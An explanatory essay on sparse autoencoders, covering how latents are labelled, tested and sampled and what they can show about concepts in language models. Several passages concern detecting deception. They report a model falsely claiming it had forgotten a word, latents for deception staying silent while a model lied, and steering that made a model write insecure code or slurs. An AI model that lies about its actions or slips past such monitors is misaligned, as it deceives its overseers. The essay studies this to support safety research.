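# What sparse dictionaries can and cannot show about the concepts in a language model

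## Sparse dictionaries and the claims made from them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a weighted sum of a few units, chosen from a set that can number in the millions. Researchers train SAEs on language models because many of the units have a meaning that a person can put into words. For example, one unit fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and another on bugs in program code. The whole set of units is called the dictionary, and each unit is called a latent, though many papers say "feature". *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) counts SAEs among the most widely used tools for extracting concepts from neural networks. Here, a concept is something a person can name and check for in a text, such as a London borough or an act of lying.

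Dictionaries particularly interest safety researchers because, if a dictionary has a latent for deception, they can check when it fires. It is harder to say whether they can conclude anything when they find no such latent, or when it stays at zero. That depends on how the dictionary is trained.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called activations. The list has a few hundred entries in the smallest research models and thousands in ordinary ones. Each list can be pictured as an arrow from the origin to a point in a space with one dimension per entry.

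In many layers each number is the output of one neuron, but trying to interpret a model one neuron at a time mostly fails. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found one neuron in a single-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in very small networks. A space of 500 dimensions has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are almost at right angles. A network can therefore give each concept its own direction, spread over many neurons, and represent more concepts than it has neurons. This causes interference, because one concept's presence then looks like a faint presence of others. The interference stays low as long as most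 concepts are absent from most texts.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the smallest possible case, in which two concepts share a single number. One concept adds 1 to the number and the other subtracts 1. A decoder that reads positive values as one concept and negative values as the other fails only when both are present and cancel to zero. If each concept occurs independently in 1% of inputs, the decoder fails on one input in 10,000. Yet a linear readout of the same number explains only half of the variance of either concept, however rare the two become. A poor score from a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on activations, is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent.

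Superposition may not be the only reason neurons respond to unrelated meanings. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of text, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires on only one kind, the average prediction loss is about 0.8. If it fires on two unrelated kinds, the loss drops to about 0.7, so training favors the neuron that mixes them.

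### How a sparse autoencoder works

If concepts are directions, an activation is a sum of the directions of whatever concepts are present, each with its own strength. An SAE tries to recover that sum from the activations alone. For an activation $x$ it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

The first step is the encoder. It gives every latent a score and sets negative scores to zero, which is all that the function ReLU does. The resulting list $z$ is much longer than $x$ and holds the activation of each latent. The second step is the decoder. Each latent has a fixed direction, one column of $W_{dec}$, and the decoder adds these directions up in proportion to the latents' activations to produce a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small on average:

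$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes latent activity, with a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses, and so pushes most latents to zero on any given token. Some designs replace the penalty with a direct limit on the number of active latents. A TopK SAE, for instance, keeps only the $k$ highest scores.

A small made-up example illustrates the two terms. Suppose activations have two entries and the dictionary has three latents: London with direction (1, 0), bridges with direction (0, 1), and Tower Bridge with direction (0.6, 0.8). A token in a passage about Tower Bridge has the activation (3, 4). If the encoder's weights for the three latents are (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (2.5, 2.5), with biases 0, 0 and −12.5, the scores are −1, −2 and 5, which ReLU turns into 0, 0 and 5. The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8)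 = (3, 4), a perfect reconstruction, so with $\lambda$ = 0.1 the loss is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Firing London at 3 and bridges at 4 would also reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the loss would be 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, so training favours the single latent.

The loss falls a little further, to 0.4975, if the Tower Bridge latent fires at 4.95 and leaves a small error. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) list this "shrinkage" among the method's known defects in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of its latents were dead, meaning that they never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, and the rest are called alive.

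### From latents to labels

No term in the dictionary's training loss measures meaning. The language model acquired whatever concepts it has during its own training. Researchers train the dictionary afterward, and its directions depend partly on its size, its sparsity setting and the text they ran through the model. They hope that these directions match the model's. Most SAEs are also built on the assumption that concepts combine by addition, as *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* points out.

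Latents come without labels, so researchers label one by collecting the passages on which it fires most strongly and looking for what the passages share. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of latents, so language models now write most labels. The practice began with neurons. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes how GPT-4 wrote and scored explanations for all 307,200 neurons of the older model GPT-2. The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the procedure to latents. Researchers gave GPT-4 five of a latent's twenty strongest text fragments, with the activation on each token rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10, and asked it for an explanation. GPT-3.5 then used that explanation to predict the latent's activations on five other strong fragments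 and five random ones.

The label depends on which passages the labelling model is given. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) reports that labels based only on the passages that activate a latent most strongly tend to be concise but miss much of what it fires on, while labels based on passages spread evenly over all activation strengths can be too broad to be useful. In a November 2026 protocol from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, the labelling model is given up to ten of the strongest passages and five from each quarter of the activation range, and a second model tests the description.

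These tests mostly establish that the concept is present when the latent fires. Templeton and colleagues call this specificity, and measured it by having another language model grade about a thousand activations of each of a few latents. They found it harder to measure sensitivity, which is how reliably the latent fires when the concept is present. Measuring sensitivity requires an unbiased supply of texts that contain the concept, and a latent may also stand for something narrower than its label suggests. Random passages on which the latent is at zero are a weak substitute, since few of them contain the concept. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore adds harder passages, on which the latent is at zero but another latent with a similar direction fires.

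### Four claims and what they count

We say that a latent tracks a concept when its firing is good evidence that the concept is present. Suppose a dictionary has $n$ alive latents, of which $m$ have a clear meaning, and the model represents $K$ concepts, of which $k$ have at least one latent that tracks them. People make four different claims from such a dictionary.

| Claim | In words | In symbols | Counted over |
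|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | At least one latent tracks concept $c$ | some latent $\ell$ tracks $c$ | one named concept |
| Interpretable share | Most latents have a clear meaning | $m/n$ is near 1 | alive latents |
| Coverage | Most of the model's concepts have a latent | $k/K$ is near 1 | concepts the model represents |
| Absence inference | No latent tracks $c$, so the model does not represent it; or the latent for $c$ is at zero on text $x$, so the model is not using $c$ there | no $\ell$ for $c$ ⇒ no $c$ in the model; $z_\ell(x) = 0$ ⇒ no $c$ in use on $x$ | one concept, or one concept on one text |

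Interpretable share looks similar to coverage, but it is measured against the number of latents in the dictionary rather than the number of concepts the model represents. For example, if a model represents 100 concepts and a dictionary trained on it has 10 latents, each clearly tracking a different concept, the interpretable share is 10/10, or 100%, while coverage is 10/100, or 10%. Checking more randomly drawn latents would not reveal this gap, because the other 90 concepts have no latents.

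If the ten latents all track varieties of one concept, coverage falls further, to 1%, while the interpretable share stays at 100%. Real dictionaries do divide concepts this way. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary and eleven finer ones in their largest. Conversely, a dictionary with one good latent for each of the 100 concepts and 900 meaningless latents has full coverage but an interpretable share of 10%.

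*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of examples and a latent as the set of inputs on which it fires. Finding the latents for a given concept and finding the concept for a given latent are then separate tasks, and their answers need not agree. In the paper's illustration, all pictures of tigers activate the same three latents, but one of the three also fires on cars.

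The two ratios also differ in a practical way. Anyone with the dictionary can count $n$, but nobody has a list of everything that a large language model represents, and Templeton and colleagues do not estimate how long that list would be for Claude 3 Sonnet. Coverage is easy to compute only where researchers have built the concepts into the model themselves.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known directions. Each activation had 100 entries and combined about 20 of 3,200 directions, some of which were common and most rare. The paper trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, which matched the data, and measured how closely the nearest latent matched each true direction. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only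 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another design, BatchTopK, closely matched 3 of the 3,200.

These percentages do not carry over to any particular language model, because the data are artificial and TopK's lead suggests that the percentages depend heavily on the design. But the results do show that reconstruction quality is not a reliable measure of coverage, even when the data fit the method's assumptions perfectly.

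### Missing latents and silent latents

An absence inference can fail in two ways. First, the dictionary may have no latent for a concept that the model represents (a missing latent). Suppose, in the Tower Bridge example, that researchers train a smaller SAE on the same model, with latents only for London and bridges, and its encoder learns the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) with zero biases. It encodes the activation (3, 4) as 3 units of London and 4 of bridges. A search of the dictionary finds no latent for Tower Bridge, although the language model has not changed. Templeton and colleagues warn against the inference with a similar case, in which latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City without any latent devoted to it. Second, the concept may lie in the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, in which case no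 combination of latents reveals it.

In the original dictionary of three latents, the London latent's activation is zero even though the passage concerns a place in London, because the more specific latent already represents London at a lower loss. The London latent is a silent latent here, meaning that it does not fire on an input where its concept is present. Researchers call this cause of silence absorption. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) illustrates it with ten words that begin with S. The best latent for "starts with S" fires on seven of them, and latents for specific words such as "short" cover the rest. The miss rate, the fraction of cases where the concept is present but the chosen latent does not fire, is 30%.

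A latent can be zero on an input even without absorption. Zhang and colleagues note that a TopK SAE sets a latent with a positive score to zero if $k$ other latents score higher on the same input.

The two failures call for different checks. Looking a concept up in the dictionary can expose a missing latent, if the researcher has other reasons to think the model represents the concept. A latent that exists but sometimes fails to activate when it should will pass that check, and researchers can find its misses only by testing it on texts that certainly contain the concept. A larger dictionary may help with the first failure but worsen the second. In the example, the dictionary of three has the Tower Bridge latent that the dictionary of two lacks, but its London latent does not activate on the passage.

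### Representing a behaviour and engaging in it

Even if a model represents lying, none of the four claims implies that it lies. A model that can summarise a novel about a swindler has to represent deception in some form, and a latent for deception should fire on the novel. Templeton and colleagues hand-picked latents from Claude 3 Sonnet, including several for deception and power-seeking. They distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. They add that a latent for dangerous AI might fire just because the model is explaining that its training made it harmless.

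Steering, which means forcing a latent's activation up or down and watching the output, provides some of the missing evidence. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature on six levels, from its statistical presence in the activations to an account of the mechanism that correctly predicts new cases. A successful intervention counts towards the fifth level, that the feature has a causal effect on behaviour. But if a model plans to lie when someone forces a latent to several times its natural maximum, the experiment shows only what effect the latent can have at that strength. Researchers would still need to observe whether the model lies in ordinary use and, if it does, whether that latent is involved.

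Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that the opacity of language models makes it hard both to rule out harmful behaviour and to find definitive evidence that the risk is real. Sparse dictionaries can help with the second problem without meeting a high standard. If one latent tracks deception and fires where the model should be reporting honestly, that is reason enough to investigate, even if every other latent is uninterpretable and most concepts have no latent.

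Clearing a model of a dangerous tendency requires both coverage and a low miss rate. In the model with 100 concepts and 10 latents, if the dangerous concept is equally likely to be any of the 100, a search of the whole dictionary has a 90% chance of overlooking it. Elhage and colleagues recognised this requirement early and hoped for a method that could enumerate every feature in a network, though they expected a capable model to represent unsavoury behaviour anyway. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* is more sceptical of any confident clearance. It grants that a deceptive model could fake its outward behaviour more easily than its internal processing, but objects that this comparison leaves out errors in the tools researchers use to read that processing.

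## What hand-picked latents establish

The best-known latents, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, come from a study of Claude 3 Sonnet that Templeton and colleagues published in May 2024. The model is long out of date, but the study is still the usual reference for what a dictionary can contain. It begins with the Golden Gate Bridge latent and three others, which respond to brain science, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. The researchers picked these four because their meanings were easy to state, and wrote that their goal was "just to demonstrate that interpretable features exist". They relied on a comparison of random samples for stronger claims about latents in general.

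Of the four claims, the easiest to show is that one latent tracks one concept, but a page of striking examples is not quite enough. The latent has to activate for the concept when its activation is weak as well as when it is strong. The match must also be more than a result of searching through a great many latents until one fits.

### Searching a dictionary of millions

To find a latent for a concept, the researchers usually wrote a prompt about it and checked which latents fired most strongly on a chosen token. On "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five strongest were for the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

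A single prompt also activates latents for punctuation, syntax and other irrelevant details. To filter these out, the researchers often used several prompts and kept only the latents that fired on all of them and on none of a contrasting set. The contrast mattered most with images, because some latents fired on many unrelated pictures. An image of Taylor Swift helped remove those latents from the results for the Golden Gate Bridge. To find a latent for unsafe code, the researchers fitted a linear classifier to latent activations on a small collection of secure and vulnerable programs. They also looked for latents whose directions were similar to those of latents they already had. Near the Golden Gate Bridge latent, they found latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio.

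Attribution, the remaining method, starts from the model's output. It estimates how much latent $i$ contributes to the model's preference for one next token, A, over another, B:

$$a_i = z_i \; d_i \cdot \nabla_x (s_A - s_B).$$

Here $z_i$ is the latent's activation, $d_i$ is its direction, and $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the model's scores for the two tokens. The gradient measures how much small changes in the activations affect the difference in scores, so $a_i$ approximates how far that difference would fall if the latent's activation were zero.

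Attribution can find latents that affect the model's output but rank low by activation. Templeton and colleagues gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The latent for his team, the Los Angeles Lakers, was only the 70th most active on the prompt, but it was among the five whose removal most weakened the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". Eight of the ten latents with the highest attribution were among the ten with the largest effects on removal, compared with three of the ten most active latents. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked.

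### Specificity and steering

For the specificity test, Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, graded how well each showcased latent's label fitted the text on which it fired:

| Score | Relation between the label and the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | Related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the token |
| 2 | Loosely related to the token, or related to the text near it |
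| 3 | Cleanly identifies the token |

Strong activations scored well for all four latents, and scores fell as activations weakened. The Golden Gate Bridge latent fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit latent on assembly instructions about which holes to put parts through.

The manual tests of another latent, for errors in code, are in some ways more convincing because the researchers tried to disprove their own label. The latent fired on a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in Python and on the same mistake in two other programming languages, but not in an English sentence. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs, which ruled out the narrower label "typos in code". The researchers do not claim that it covers every kind of error.

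Steering tests whether the latent also affects the model's output in the way its label suggests. When the Golden Gate Bridge latent was set to ten times its highest natural activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. With the code-error latent at three times its maximum, the model produced an error message for a correct program. With the same latent at minus five times its maximum, the model was given a program with a real bug and produced the output of the correct version. The labels came only from text that activates the latents, so they gain independent support when steering has the expected effect in contexts where the latent was inactive.

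However, the two tests can disagree. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and the model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word. They had ranked 39 latents by how strongly their activations were associated with the model's answers on such tasks. Setting the top-ranked latent to zero barely changed the probability, while setting the 23rd to zero raised it to 0.403. They chose this example after the main analysis, but the main results agree with it. Across four model-dictionary pairs, predictions based on association got the direction of the effect right for 17–35% of the single-latent removals that had any effect, compared with 91–97% for predictions based on gradients.

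An existence claim, as defined here, needs only the firing test, so a latent whose removal changes nothing may still be good evidence that a concept is present. Steering supports the further claim that the model's output depends on the latent's direction, at least at the strength applied. When Templeton and colleagues set a latent for hatred and slurs to twenty times its maximum, the model alternated between writing racist abuse and expressing disgust at it. They note that this does not mean the model would normally write such things.

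### Unsafe code and internal conflict

Several of the study's latents concern ways a model could do harm. The one for unsafe code fires on security vulnerabilities and even on images of people bypassing security measures. When this latent was set to five times its maximum activation, the model wrote a C program that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text and then copied the text into that space, causing a buffer overflow, a common security hole. Without steering, the model wrote the program correctly.

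In the most interesting case, the researchers asked the model to forget a word, which a model of this type cannot do while the word is still in its input. The model falsely answered that it had forgotten the word. The researchers noticed that one of the latents active just before this answer fires on descriptions of dilemmas and inner conflict. When they set that latent to twice its maximum, the model answered with the word and an explanation that it could not forget it. A different latent, for openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer.

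The internal-conflict latent was active before one false answer, and raising it made the model answer truthfully. This does not establish that the latent detects untruthfulness in general. The researchers chose it after seeing which latents were active on this prompt, and they do not report how often it fires before truthful answers. If it fires whenever a request is awkward, using it to detect lies would produce mostly false alarms. The honesty latent also corrected the answer, so the correction does not show that the internal-conflict latent helped produce the false claim. Relying on a latent's label could also miss lies, since in other experiments latents labeled as related to deception were inactive while a model lied.

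The case does show an advantage of searching a dictionary. A linear probe can find only a concept that someone has already chosen, and the researchers would not have thought to look for internal conflict. In a few case studies, they also built probes from the same handful of examples that had led them to a latent. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions from the text that activated it, and most failed to steer the model as expected.

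Templeton and colleagues warn repeatedly against reading much into the mere existence of such latents, which they find unsurprising in a model trained on many stories of betrayal, flattery and killer robots. They think the discovery should not change anyone's estimate of how dangerous models are, but that it is a reason to study when these latents fire. They say many of the latents could plausibly be useful for safety, but that they have not shown this for any of them.

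### Labels that fit only the strongest activations

Most of a latent's activations may be much weaker than those researchers used to label it. Readers of the study pointed out that the grader rated text as "irrelevant" at the Golden Gate Bridge latent's median activation. If so, the latent's firing is poor evidence that the text relates to the bridge unless one also knows how strongly it fired.

Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for why weak activations are less specific. Activation strength might reflect the model's confidence that the concept is present, or how central an example is. The dictionary might have separated concepts imperfectly, or the label might be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low activations. They mainly reply that weak activations matter less because the strongest ones influence the model's behaviour most. They also found that setting weak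 activations to zero can improve specificity without adding much reconstruction error.

This reply saves the existence claim by limiting it to activations above a certain strength. Such a threshold can exclude many activations that do concern the bridge. Suppose a latent fires strongly on 100 tokens and weakly on 900, and that 95 of the strong activations and 270 of the weak ones concern the bridge. Without the threshold, 36.5% of the activations concern the bridge. With it, 95% do, but the threshold excludes 270 of the 365 activations that concern the bridge, or 74%. That loss is acceptable for an existence claim, but not for a monitor that must not overlook the concept.

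### Matches that the search itself produces

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions of its brain that appeared to respond. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. In a small demonstration, an uncorrected analysis of an untrained language model with random weights still found statistically significant correlations between the model's activity and whether a film review was positive.

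The smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 1,048,576 latents. If none of them were related to deception, a test with the usual 5% threshold would still pick out about 52,000. To keep the chance of any false match at 5%, the threshold for each latent would have to be about 1 in 21 million.

Small sets of prompts cannot provide evidence that strong. Suppose a researcher has five prompts about deception and five about other things, and looks for latents that are more active on all of the first five than on any of the others. There are 252 ways to choose five prompts out of ten, so a latent that ranks the prompts at random has a 1/252 chance of separating them perfectly. In a dictionary of this size, about 4,160 latents would do so by luck. Testing those latents on a few new prompts would eliminate most of them. About 17 would pass a second test on ten new prompts, and a third set of ten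 would probably eliminate the rest.

This calculation treats every latent as active to some degree on every prompt, but most latents fire rarely. One that fires at random on 1% of prompts would fire on five in a row only once in ten billion tries. For rare latents, the greater risk is that the chosen prompts share something besides the concept. Texts about deception may share a vocabulary or a tone, and a latent that responds to that vocabulary will pass new tests drawn from the same kind of text, no matter how many are run.

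Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether latents that seem to detect reasoning respond to particular words instead, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 latents that best separated step-by-step reasoning from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few tokens that strongly activate each latent into text without reasoning. This alone raised the activation of 45–90% of the latents, depending on the combination and counting small effects. For 248 of the remaining latents, a language model wrote text without reasoning that activated the latent, and paraphrased reasoning that barely activated it. None of the 248 passed this test. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down".

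Their standard is stricter than an existence claim requires. It penalises a latent for not activating on paraphrases, and the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. "Reasoning" would be the wrong label for a latent that activates on "Let's break down", even though the latent may be fair evidence of reasoning in ordinary text. People who write those words often go on to reason, but the latent would no longer provide that evidence if the wording changed.

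*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful search. The researchers trained a dictionary of 1,024 latents on a model that reconstructs the directions of neutrinos from flashes of light in the Antarctic ice. Among other things, they looked for latents that distinguish clean events from noisy ones. They used separate sets of events to train the dictionary, find candidates and confirm them, and set the thresholds for passing before each confirmation. They also compared clean and noisy events that were similar in total light, number of pulses and direction, so that a latent that tracks brightness, for example, could not be mistaken for one that tracks cleanness.

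Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a latent is more active on a random event with the property than on a random event of the opposite kind. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level. The table shows results for four candidates on the events used for the search. Enrichment is how many times more common the property is among the 1% of events with the highest activations than among all events.

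| Latent | Property | Enrichment in top 1% | AUROC | Lowest AUROC after matching | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | Clean | 15.4 | 0.913 | 0.818 | Accepted |
| 946 | Clean | 15.2 | 0.601 | 0.510 | Rejected |
| 195 | Noisy | 7.1 | 0.832 | 0.827 | Accepted |
| 261 | Noisy | 19.0 | 0.661 | 0.642 | Rejected |

The strongest activations alone would make latent 946 look as good as latent 640, and latent 261 look better than latent 195. After matching, latent 946 performs close to chance, so something other than cleanness explains most of its apparent success. The verdict on latent 261 is more debatable because it fires on only 2.4% of events. That lowers its AUROC, but an existence claim does not require a latent to detect every case.

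The accepted latents also illustrate why steering is a separate test, because a latent can track a property of the input without a given output depending on it. Latent 640 tracks clean events, but removing it changed the error in the reconstructed direction by 0.03 degrees, about the same as removing an unrelated latent. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also trained a second output on the same activations to predict the size of that error, and removing latent 640 raised the predicted error by roughly a third.

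Nobody can measure deception in text the way physicists can measure the brightness and noise of every event. Where labelled text exists, statistical corrections can limit false matches. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tested 512 latents of a small language model for a link to positive or negative sentiment. The method gives each latent an artificial decoy with similar statistics but no link to the label, and keeps the latents that predict the label clearly better than their decoys do. With a target of at most 10% false matches, it kept 129 latents, of which about 13 could be expected to be false.

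By these standards, the match between the Golden Gate Bridge latent and its label is not luck. The label fit the latent's strong activations in a large sample of text, and the latent was the most active one on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Korean and Greek. The evidence that the internal-conflict latent is a sign of untruthfulness is much weaker, because it comes from one prompt.

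### Coffee and coffins

Outsiders cannot repeat the work on Claude 3 Sonnet, because Anthropic has not released the model. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried the same methods on the open model Llama 3.1 8B, using public dictionaries with about 33,000 latents for each of its 32 layers. They reproduced the basic results. A latent in layer 18 fired on coffee in English, German and Japanese, and fired more strongly the more closely a sentence concerned coffee. When they steered with it, the model's answer about its favourite drink changed from a margarita to coffee.

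Other latents did not match their labels. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", fires on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it, the model continued a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin". A "Morocco" latent fires on "morsel" and "morals", and one supposedly about climate change fires on almost 97% of all tokens. A latent labelled "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" responds to "cup of poison" but not to the word "coffee" on its own. Steering was also unreliable. Weak steering with a tennis latent changed the model's answer when asked for its favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only stronger steering produced tennis.

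Ronge and colleagues conclude from this that the method is not dependable enough for safety-critical use. They also object that published work tends to show the most successful latents and leave the proportion of failures unclear. They think companies that study models closed to outside audit have a special duty to report fully.

A bad latent in one dictionary does not discredit a good one in another, and the layer-18 coffee latent is an example of a good one. Some of the failures are also errors in the labels rather than the latents. "Words containing 'coff'" is a clear description, and steering had the effects it predicts. The labels were generated automatically, and a few tests with similar-looking words would have exposed the mistake. The dictionaries were also far smaller than those for Claude 3 Sonnet, and the coffin latent is close to the model's output, where latents may have more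 to do with the next token than with meaning.

These replies defend the existence claim, but they don't help someone who wants to rely on a label without testing it. They also don't answer the complaint about selective presentation, which applies to the critics too. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples, and they acknowledge that they lacked the resources for a representative survey. The study of Claude 3 Sonnet establishes that some latents are well labelled, and their paper adds that some are labelled badly.

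Neither set of examples shows what share of latents is interpretable. If a reader finds 50 latents in the Claude 3 Sonnet study convincing, the interpretable share of the largest dictionary's roughly 12 million alive latents could still be anywhere from 0.0004%, if all the others are meaningless, to 100%. The examples cannot narrow this range, because the study does not count the latents that the researchers looked at and passed over. They are even weaker evidence of coverage, since the same dictionary lacks a latent for about 40% of London's boroughs. The neutrino study does allow a rate, because it screened all 1,024 latents against a fixed list of properties. Three passed in the model's final layer, or about 0.3%. This is a lower limit on the interpretable share, since other latents may track properties that were not on the list.

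## What random samples of latents establish

Testing every latent, as the neutrino study did, is impractical in a dictionary of millions, but researchers can draw a random sample and judge every latent in it. Each alive latent is equally likely to be chosen, so the share of interpretable latents in the sample estimates the share in the dictionary, which the share in a hand-picked set does not.

### From a sample to a rate

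Suppose a researcher draws $n$ latents and finds that a share $\hat{p}$ of them has a clear meaning. If the dictionary is much larger than the sample, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the share in the whole dictionary is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}.$$

If 70 of 100 randomly drawn latents are interpretable, the 95% confidence interval for the share of interpretable latents in the whole dictionary runs from 61% to 79%. The formula for the interval does not include the size of the dictionary, so 100 draws give as precise an estimate for 12 million latents as for 100,000. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many draws.

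The formula fails when every latent in the sample is interpretable, because the interval then has zero width. If a share $q$ of the dictionary is uninterpretable, the chance of $n$ draws without a single failure is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If all 100 randomly sampled latents are interpretable, then by the rule of three, the uninterpretable share of the dictionary is below about 3%, at 95% confidence. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has roughly 12 million alive latents, so up to about 360,000 of them could still be uninterpretable.

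Both calculations assume that the draw was random and that the judge made no mistakes. Neither is safe to assume.

### Ratings of sampled latents

In their 2023 study of a one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues tested whether their best examples were typical. One of them, Adam Jermyn, scored latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He scored weak and strong activations separately, because a neuron with several meanings can seem to have only one if the judge sees just its strongest activations. He gave each unit up to 14 points, based on his confidence in his interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fit both the text and the next tokens that the unit made more likely. The researchers considered a unit quite interpretable if it scored above 8. The median latent scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which meant that Jermyn could not even form a hypothesis about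 it.

A median of 12 means that at least half of the latents' scores are above 8, but we can't tell from it how many others are. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 412 ranges of activation that Jermyn scored came from only 162 latents and neurons, and different ranges of one latent probably tend to succeed or fail together.

Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation of each and used it to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the latents, which also scored better on the specificity scale described earlier. The researchers also inspected 50 random latents and 50 random neurons by hand and found that the neurons typically responded to several unrelated contexts.

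These results support the claim that latents are easier to interpret than neurons, but they do not establish what share of latents is interpretable. A dictionary with 30% clear latents, for example, would still beat a set of neurons of which 5% were clear. To measure the share, the researchers would have had to set a pass mark and count the latents above it.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) measures how interpretable latents are with a test that needs no written label. The judge sees five short passages and has to find the one that does not activate the latent. The other four activate it to a similar degree. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The researchers took the test themselves on 56 latents from four dictionaries for SmolLM2, a small model with 135 million parameters, and averaged 65%. They scored over 80% on a third of the latents and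 below 30% on one in seven.

The judges saw only about 10 to 20 sets of passages per latent, so luck explains some of the spread in their accuracy. A judge whose true accuracy on a latent is 65% will get at least eight out of ten sets right about a quarter of the time.

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the intruder test to a model of biological molecules. Of 141 sampled latents, 61 did better than chance at the 5% significance level. The table gives the shares from both papers, with intervals calculated using the formula above, which assumes that each sample was drawn at random.

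| Work | Latents judged | Pass mark | Share passing | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | 56 | Accuracy over 80% | 33% | 21–46% |
| Paulo and Belrose | 56 | Accuracy of at least 30% | 86% | 77–95% |
| *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* | 141 | Better than chance | 43% | 35–51% |

The first two rows describe the same latents and the same answers, but with different pass marks. Changing the pass mark affects the interpretable share far more than sampling error does, so a figure such as "86% interpretable" means little without its pass mark.

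### Which latents count

The share of latents found interpretable also depends on which ones researchers leave out. Before sampling, Bricken and colleagues excluded 168 dead latents from their dictionary of 4,096, along with 292 that fired on fewer than one example in a million. They report that almost none of these rare latents are interpretable, and they regard them as an artefact of training. Even if all the remaining 3,636 latents were interpretable, they would make up 93% of the alive latents and 89% of the dictionary. In the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, interpretable latents could make up at most 35% of the total, because the rest are dead.

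Latents that fire often can also be hard to interpret. The Boltz-1 sample came from latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles of firing frequency. The researchers had first tried a higher-frequency band and found almost no latents with a clear meaning. Their 43% therefore applies only to the band they sampled.

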